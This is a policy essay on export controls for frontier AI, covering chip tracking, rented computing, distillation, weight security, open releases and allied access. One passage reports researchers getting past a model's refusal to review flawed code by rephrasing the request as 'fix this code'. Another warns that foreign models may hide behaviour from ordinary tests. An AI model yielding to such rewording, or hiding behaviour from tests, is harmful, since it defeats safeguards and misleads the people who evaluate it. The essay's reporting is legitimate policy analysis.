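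The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned of a diversion. The Korea Times describes the bill as bipartisan, but Congress had not passed it when Huang testified. In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of successfully lobbying against new chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

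Nvidia has introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help detect and prevent smuggling. Its value against a determined smuggler depends on whether the chips can run without it.

### Counters and licences inside chips

Researchers have proposed building other controls into the hardware. A counter could record how many operations a chip performs, which would let an inspector check a developer's claim about training compute. With a built-in licence, the chip would need a signed digital permit that expires, and without a new one it would slow down or stop. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

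If permits lasted 90 days, a smuggled chip would be useful for at most 90 days. In another design, about 10,000 small security blocks, each with around 40,000 transistors, would control different parts of the chip. Together they would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

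| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Record each chip's owner from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Timed location check | Limit how far away a chip can be | Near-term in software; a tamper-resistant version needs research |
| Operation counter | Measure how much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Built-in licence | Slow or stop a chip without a valid permit | Needs research |
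| Limits on links between chips | Prevent anyone from building a large cluster | Speculative when built into the chip |
| Joint approval of training runs | Require several parties to sign before training starts | Speculative |

The H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and ordinary firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a reliable version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, reliable counters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Millions of older chips would still be in use during that time.

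No chip is completely secure against a state that can take it apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari therefore proposes a more modest standard, under which cheating costs companies more than complying and inspectors can find evidence if a state tampers with chips.

The political objection to built-in licences may be harder to overcome. The US government could use them to disable lawfully purchased chips in Indonesia as well as smuggled ones in China. That would give importing countries a good reason to buy other chips, and criminals or a hostile state might also learn to disable chips this way.

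### Finding data centres

Chip tracking works best when it starts at the factory. Chips that have already disappeared are much harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies locating them as the part of enforcement most likely to fail. The paper cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be traced to an owner. A separate survey, limited to large data centres, located only 15 per cent of the chips.

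Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and a data centre with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

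The November rule applies to rentals of 758 H100s or more. The smallest number that satellites can reliably detect is about thirteen times larger, so BIS has to learn about such rentals from suppliers, operators and informants.

### Customers for rented computing

Data-centre operators usually screen their customers through a process borrowed from banking, called "know your customer". The operator asks for registration documents, the names of directors and the purpose of the rental. It also asks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, because a customer registered in Malaysia with a Malaysian director may still belong to a firm in Shenzhen.

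Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI developer that trained models in a Malaysian data centre. The developer's Singapore subsidiary signed the first agreement. When Singapore tightened its rules, the data centre's operator asked the developer to register a company in Malaysia. The operator knew who its customer was, but someone reading only the contract would have seen a Malaysian firm.

Ownership can be unclear even for very large companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed had a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China. Press reports described Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. If investigators cannot establish who owns a company of that size, a data centre's sales team is unlikely to establish who owns a small customer through a quick check.

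Operators do not share a list of suspicious customers, so a company that one operator rejects can apply to the next. A shared register would help, but it would give governments a detailed record of who rents computing power, and honest customers would worry about leaks to competitors.

### What an operator can learn without reading the data

An operator can learn a good deal about a customer's work from its own billing and maintenance records. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks, uses steady power and moves a lot of data between the chips. Answering users' questions requires less communication between chips, and the traffic rises and falls during the day.

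Ansari reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The users in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when a customer tries to disguise a job.

Software that detects AI training can be 95 per cent accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs in a month, 20 of them AI training, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the other 980, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

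Telling AI from other work is less useful in a data centre full of AI chips, where nearly all the jobs are AI. An operator there needs to know whose model it is, and power readings could not show whether the Dutch company was training a model for itself or for a bank in Beijing. They might not show whether a model was an exempt recommender or a chatbot either.

A customer could in principle use a chip's protected area to prove certain facts about its computations without revealing the data. Ansari reports that this did not yet work for jobs spread across several of Nvidia's chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

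### Pooled and resold capacity

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. It reaches this estimate largely by subtracting from total sales the chips sold to China, those owned by companies that do not rent them out, and those reserved for leading American laboratories. An error in any of these figures changes the result, and the result does not measure how many chips Chinese companies are renting.

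Resale makes it harder to tell who is using chips and how much. One company may own the chips, a second rent them in bulk, and a third sell them by the hour to users. The owner knows the second company but perhaps not the third or its users. If two resellers serve the same Chinese company, each sees only part of its use, and adding up the resellers' sales could count the same chips twice.

Compute thresholds are also hard to verify when customers share a pool of chips, because their use varies. Suppose 50 customers share 2,000 H100s, and the customers from restricted countries together use 400 on an average day, or 6.3 million TPP. On a busy night they use 900, or 14.2 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. A monthly bill would show only the average, so the operator would have to track continuously how many chips customers of each nationality of ownership are using. Few billing systems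 were designed to do this.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without customer checks, the US government cannot know how China is using this computing power. That seems right, but the checks depend on accurate information about who owns the customers.

Operators appear to be taking the new rule seriously. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the region now has spare computing capacity, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Some of those chips may go to new customers whose owners are harder to identify.

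### Who is using a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model sees every request but often cannot be sure who sent it. A user's IP address gives a rough location, although common privacy services such as VPNs can make the user appear to be in another country. A payment card shows where a bank issued it. Neither establishes nationality, because a French student in Boston may have an American address, phone number and bank card.

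The provider would need a passport or similar document to establish nationality. About half of Americans have no valid passport, and a driving licence does not prove citizenship. The provider would also have to recognise green cards and refugee papers, because export law does not treat their holders as foreign persons. It would then need to confirm that the person who passed the check was the person using the account.

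Users are also harder to verify when the customer is a business. A bank may connect its own software to Quillmere's model and let 20,000 employees use it, but Quillmere would see only one account. Only the bank could check its staff, and Quillmere would have to trust the bank's results.

Suppose Quillmere has 100 million users and pays an outside company $1 to check each one. The first round costs $100 million. If the system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of users, a million people lose access until someone reviews their documents. Everyone else has to trust Quillmere or its contractor to keep a copy of their passport safe from thieves. People would also be less willing to ask about an illness or an abusive employer if their legal name were attached to the question.

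Those drawbacks make identity checks hard to justify for ordinary use, particularly since a hostile intelligence service can obtain a real person's documents more easily than most criminals can. The checks make more sense for a few dangerous functions. Quillmere could let anyone use the model to translate letters but require proof of identity from those who want help testing networks for weaknesses. With far fewer people to check, the company would have time to check them properly.

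### Distillation

Providers can rarely detect distillation from a single question, so they look for patterns across requests and accounts, such as thousands of questions built from the same template, accounts that share payment details, or systematic requests for the model's reasoning on one type of problem. They can then close the accounts, limit how much each customer may use, and hide or summarise the reasoning that makes answers especially useful for training. These measures also affect innocent customers, such as a company that sends thousands of similar questions to compare models before buying one.

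In the best-documented case, Anthropic in February 2026 accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so reviewing accounts one at a time would miss much of the activity.

The figures are Anthropic's own, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Even if the figures are right, 16 million exchanges at an assumed 2,000 tokens each would produce only 32 billion tokens, about a three-hundredth of the 10 trillion used in the earlier example of a distilled model. This is enough to teach a model particular skills, such as programming, but not to make a complete copy, and the developer would need to get most of its training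 data elsewhere.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion about Moonshot's model. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to its ability but falls far short of fully explaining it, and he points to the model's much larger size.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly finding distillation harder. Better detection can limit future copying, but it cannot recover answers a developer has already saved or remove what a model has learned from them.

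### Securing weights abroad

A developer may not notice that someone has stolen its model weights, because copying them leaves the original file in place, whereas stealing a chip leaves an empty slot. The copy works as well as the original, and its holder can make more. A court can order one person to delete their copy but cannot know whether anyone else has one.

The weights file is also small compared with the data centre that runs it. If each of the 2 trillion parameters in Quillmere's model takes one byte, the file occupies 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take less than half an hour to transfer over a 10-gigabit connection.

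This suggests a useful defence, which is to cap the rate at which the servers can send out data. The 758 H100s discussed earlier would produce about 94,000 tokens a second, or less than 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per token. With a cap at that rate, copying the weights would take about two months, even if the thief used the entire connection. A real service would need some spare capacity, but the cap should still prevent a sudden transfer of terabytes and make any attempt easy to spot.

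Quillmere would need several other protections in its Malaysian data centre. It could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in the United States, releasing them only to servers verified to be running approved software. It could require two people to authorise any administrative access, vet staff, and keep logs that local employees cannot alter. If it stopped trusting the site, it could withhold the keys.

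The weights are most exposed while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt them. An H100 has a protected mode that can hide data from the operator, but Ansari reports that this protection covered only one chip at a time. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Quillmere's model needs at least 25 of them. Newer chips may remove the one-chip limit. Ansari also notes that the H100's protections do not prevent physical attacks on the chip, so guards and locked doors still matter.

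A government can inspect these arrangements before allowing the export. Afterwards, it relies on Quillmere to notice and report any theft. Keeping the weights in Oregon removes the risk from Malaysian staff and courts, though hackers can still attack the servers there.

### After an open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get a copy without stealing it. Removing the file from the hosting website does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and users may keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. They can also rename the model and remove information about its origin. A licence may forbid dangerous uses, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify and sue.

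Running the largest open models still takes expensive hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes and that the configuration used by Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips. Few people own that many. But 64 H100s total only about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the November rule's threshold, so a Chinese company could rent them abroad without crossing it. Smaller open models run on a single chip.

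How much an open release gives away depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag by finding the first public closed model that matched an open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

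The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka compares only public models, so the gap to the best models inside American companies is probably larger.

Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

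The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident.

### Ranking the five

The table runs from the easiest to control to the hardest. Rented computing is above chips because an operator can cut off a customer without having to recover any hardware. This order is debatable, because a government can count chips leaving a factory more easily than it can identify the people who rent them.

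| | What someone can observe | What someone can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted access | The provider sees every request but may not know who sent it | The provider can close an account in minutes, but the user keeps earlier answers |
| 2. Rented computing | The operator sees the customer and its usage, but may not know who controls the customer or what the work is for | The operator can end the rental quickly, but the customer keeps any model it has trained |
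| 3. Chips | Researchers can trace about three-quarters to an owner, but far fewer to a building | The supplier can refuse further sales; recovering chips abroad usually needs the local government's help |
| 4. Closed weights | The developer can monitor its own copies but may not notice a theft | The developer can withhold keys from a data centre, but cannot recall a stolen copy |
| 5. Open weights | The first website can count downloads, but nobody can track later copies | Nobody can recall the weights; chip controls limit who can run the largest models |

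## Whether restricting access abroad makes a country safer

A control that works as intended can still leave a country less safe if rivals find a substitute and allies lose tools they need. Supporters of restriction have to show that frontier AI gives its holder a real security advantage, that rivals cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, that the delay lasts long enough to be useful, and that the gain outweighs the harm to allies and industry. Opponents would rather spread American AI as widely as possible, because customers who depend on it stay within American influence. The US government is trying both to restrict access and to spread American AI.

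### What the advantage consists of

The clearest advantage is in finding software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview version of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. A country that has such a model before its rivals can repair its own systems first, and its spies can exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. In one defensive example from July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for developers to fix it. Only attackers had previously known about the flaw.

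The advantage is smaller than it sounds because most intruders still get in through unpatched systems and weak passwords. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. If so, a cheap, six-month-old model may meet most of their needs, though a military hacking unit would still want the best one.

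Attackers and defenders also need much the same help. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the research behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Researchers planted flaws in code and gave it to Fable 5. When the model refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code", a request that programmers at a hospital make every day. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the research, concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity.

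### China's shortage of computing power

There is good evidence that China lacks an equivalent to the restricted chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's total, which implies that the country had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is roughly a tenth of the 20 million or so sold worldwide since 2022, although it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American Action Forum describes the share held by Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, as small but growing. In early 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip speed and manufacturing technology.

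Chinese developers have themselves described a shortage of computing power. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run than those of closed competitors. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research. These statements fit the hardware estimates, though developers have some reason to blame chips for a weak model.

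The shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that they have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would need about fifteen months to match a given American model (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years). The actual gap has been about half that. The comparison is rough because a national total does not determine the size of any one company's training run. Still, rented chips and distillation probably explain part of the difference.

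Openness may also explain some of it. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories gain from publishing their weights and charging low prices, because wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Restriction could also encourage China to make better chips. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, cite Federal Reserve research that found Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with others, including Chinese ones. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) sets out the resulting argument for limited sales: a complete ban could speed up the search for substitutes, while a steady supply of second-best chips could keep buyers "in a long-term follower position".

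That argument assumes that American sales would reduce China's efforts to make its own chips. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), Beijing wants to control the whole industry, from chips to applications. If China will pursue that goal regardless of what the United States sells, each H200 sold adds to China's computing power without slowing Huawei much.

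### What a few months can buy

Restricting models is harder to justify than restricting chips, because good substitutes appear within months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, describes an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In September, an American developer reported that the model's ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

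The committees conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. But the lead was still about five months by their own dates, and Anthropic had presumably had Mythos for some time before announcing it.

A five-month lead can be useful. Suppose that American defenders use a new model to look for flaws, and each month fix a fifth of those that remain. After five months, about 33 per cent of the flaws are left for a rival with an equally good model to find, compared with 51 per cent after three months. The repair rate is invented, but the example shows why supporters of restriction care about small changes in the lead, and why a lead helps little if nobody uses it to fix flaws.

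Allies get only part of this benefit. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, people in Jakarta are safer too. But nobody in the United States will fix a British hospital's own booking system, so the hospital's security staff need access to the model during the delay.

Supporters also have to show that the restriction causes the delay. American companies lead mainly because they train better models. Keeping foreigners off a hosted model extends that lead only if rivals would otherwise have distilled the model or used it in attacks. Chip controls affect a rival's own training more directly, but the American Action Forum expects them to slow China rather than stop it, as Western controls slowed the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

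### The cost to American companies

Chinese customers accounted for more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Bloomfield and Gordon cite an estimate by Federal Reserve researchers that chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. This measures what investors expected to lose, so it can't be compared directly with a gain in security. The loss matters for security because companies with a smaller market tend to spend less on the research that produces the American lead.

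The losses also make the policy unstable. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 per cent of American research and development, so technology companies had little reason to fight its export controls. By 2024 its share was 19 per cent, and companies that depended on Chinese sales lobbied hard against the rules. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that alternating between strict and lax controls is worse than keeping to either, because China can stock up in the lax periods and American companies can't predict which markets they will have.

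They propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries. They accept that in the short run a chip China does not buy goes to someone else, because chipmakers already sell everything they can make, but they expect the size of the market to affect long-term investment. That seems plausible, though it means the harm to research would take years to appear.

### The case for spreading American AI

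Companies that build their products on one supplier's chips and software find it expensive to switch, and advocates of exports want that supplier to be American. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that technical standards and rules of use spread along with the technology. If the United States withholds its technology, customers can buy from other countries. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) points out that Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", which combines Chinese chips, cloud services and models for buyers with little technical expertise.

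The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a country cooperating in exchange for access. Fudan University reports that the country accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Few other countries have that much to invest. In November 2026 the United States also agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

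Officials considered applying such terms much more widely. A draft rule that became public in March 2026 would have required host governments to give security assurances and recipients to invest in American AI for the largest projects, defined as those with more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The administration withdrew the draft that month. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, had objected that requiring licences worldwide suggested officials wanted bargaining power over allies rather than security.

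#### The American AI Exports Program

An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which the government now calls the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages for foreign buyers. According to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries. Chosen groups get priority when they apply for export licences and federal financing, and American officials promote their packages abroad.

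Companies submitted 78 applications, and on 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection brings government support, not an export contract, so it is too early to judge whether the programme increases sales. A second route, for groups formed around a single deal, opened on 30 November.

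The department announced the licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries on the same day it named the 33 groups. A chosen group that sells chips to a Malaysian company may therefore need a licence it did not need before, and may get priority when it applies.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could end up taking credit for deals that companies would have made anyway. The deals that do need its help are the most likely to be bad business. The countries where China competes hardest matter most to the argument for exports, but they are also the most inclined to buy from both sides. Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend choosing the markets first, then supporting projects there that customers would find hard to replace.

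### Chinese models in American companies

While the United States promotes its AI abroad, Chinese open-weight models have become popular with American companies. The congressional committees spent seven months investigating why, using evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

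*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of its American traffic, measured in tokens. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, but its figures also exclude companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

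The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast once companies have built it into other products. The committees also warn that China supports its developers with state money to make other countries dependent. They add that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

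The comparison with Huawei is weaker in one respect, because network equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. China could refuse to release the next version, but a company could switch to another model. Anysphere has told the committees that it plans to explore moving away from Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

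A hidden flaw would be more serious. The committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect some of the ways Chinese models behave differently. Uren finds this vague, since it could be true of any AI system. DoorDash treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, a sensible precaution with American models too. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects many companies to ignore security to save money.

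The committees' best-supported security concern is that attackers can use Chinese models. They cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But a ban on Chinese models in American offices would not have stopped this attacker.

The committees make twelve recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that these include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training. This would address the lack of a cheap American alternative, which the committees call a cause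 of the problem, but it would also give foreign attackers another capable model to download.

### Allies after June 2026

European governments had worried for years about depending on American technology. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June 2026, some businesses lost them mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise that allied defenders lost the models overnight, while attackers could still use open-weight models and ordinary commercial accounts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

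Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans were wrong to see the order as a weapon against them. The argument relies on press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. Export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, was simply the fastest tool available. Christakis still criticises that distinction, because the order covered allied experts who protect critical infrastructure but not American criminals.

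This account is convincing for the first two weeks but fits the last four days less well, because on 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Chatham House reports that all of them were American. The government's motive also makes no difference to a hospital that has lost a tool, although it helps predict whether the same thing will happen again.

#### The Galileo precedent

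Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally for decades, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that even allies will build a duplicate when they cannot fully trust a promise of access.

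The precedent is a better guide to what allies will want than to what they can afford. A navigation system remains useful for years, but a frontier model soon falls behind. The same article projects that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year, one run would cost between $14 billion and $43 billion three years later. Growth may slow before then, but Europe would still have to keep paying for new models to keep up.

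#### What importing states can do

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most states not to try to train frontier models. They propose four cheaper forms of protection:

- Governments should negotiate access guarantees, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends.
- They should run models for sensitive work in data centres at home, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
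- They should store the weights of good open models themselves, and regularly practise switching to them.
- Smaller states should pool their money and computing power, as European countries do with supercomputers.

A reserve model is affordable. At $2 an hour each, the 64 chips needed to run Kimi K3 cost about $1.1 million a year. That pays for a single installation, and a government would need many more to serve its hospitals, power companies and ministries. An older model may be good enough for routine work such as sorting security alerts, but it would be less help against an attacker who has a better one.

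A country that runs models at home still depends on foreign chips. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Installed chips would keep working after an embargo, which gives the country some time. The country would lose that time if the United States required chips to have built-in licences that expire.

Most of the open-weight models that an importing state could hold in reserve are Chinese. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to publish a joint defence of open weights. If such limits extended to allies, the US government could cut an importing state off from both its main model and its reserve. The proposal is therefore to store the weights rather than rely on a website to supply them.

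### China's own controls

Beijing could also cut off the supply of new models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

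China would therefore restrict different routes from the ones the United States has tried to control:

| Route | United States | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a closed model to a foreign data centre | No specific control on weights since November 2026 | Covered if the model is restricted |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | The government restricted two models for eighteen days in June 2026 | Not covered |
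| Weights already published | Exempt | Exempt |
| A new open release | No licence needed | Simplified licensing for listed technology |

A bank in Jakarta could keep using a restricted Chinese model on servers in Hangzhou, but the developer might need a licence to install the same model in the bank's own data centre. This lets China earn money from foreign users while keeping the weights at home. It is less useful against a foreign hacker, who needs only an account to use the hosted model.

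New releases matter most to states that rely on Chinese open models. The draft would not affect the copies they already have, but even simplified licensing would let officials delay or refuse a release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. How much this limits open models will depend on how strictly officials apply it.

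### Where the two sides disagree

Whether restricting access abroad makes a country safer depends largely on how long its lead lasts and what happens during it. CSIS observed in 2025 that if artificial general intelligence were two or three years away, American officials might accept alienating other countries. On that view, even a few months could be decisive, because the leader might use its models to improve the next ones faster. Someone who expects gradual progress will see a five-month lead as a chance to fix some software, and will worry more about losing customers for a decade.

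People also disagree about whether substitutes are good enough, partly because they have different tasks in mind. Airbnb is satisfied with an Alibaba model for customer support, but the same model might be useless for finding a new flaw in a browser. Restriction makes more sense for tasks like finding browser flaws, where the best American models are hard to replace, than for customer support, where it mainly sends buyers to a competitor.

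The policy of spreading American AI depends on foreign governments believing they will keep their access. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, describes American control of frontier models as a chokepoint, like China's control of magnets, and warns that other countries may choose independence even if it means weaker models. The United States gains influence from being able to cut customers off, but each time it cuts one off, the others have more reason to leave.

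A written guarantee would help only if the Commerce Department could not cancel it with another letter, so it would probably need a statute or a treaty. Even then, protecting Britain's access would conflict with preventing theft. If Quillmere puts its model in a British data centre but keeps the encryption keys in Oregon, Washington can still order it to withhold them. Giving the keys to the British government would make Britain's access much safer, but thieves would have another place to steal them.
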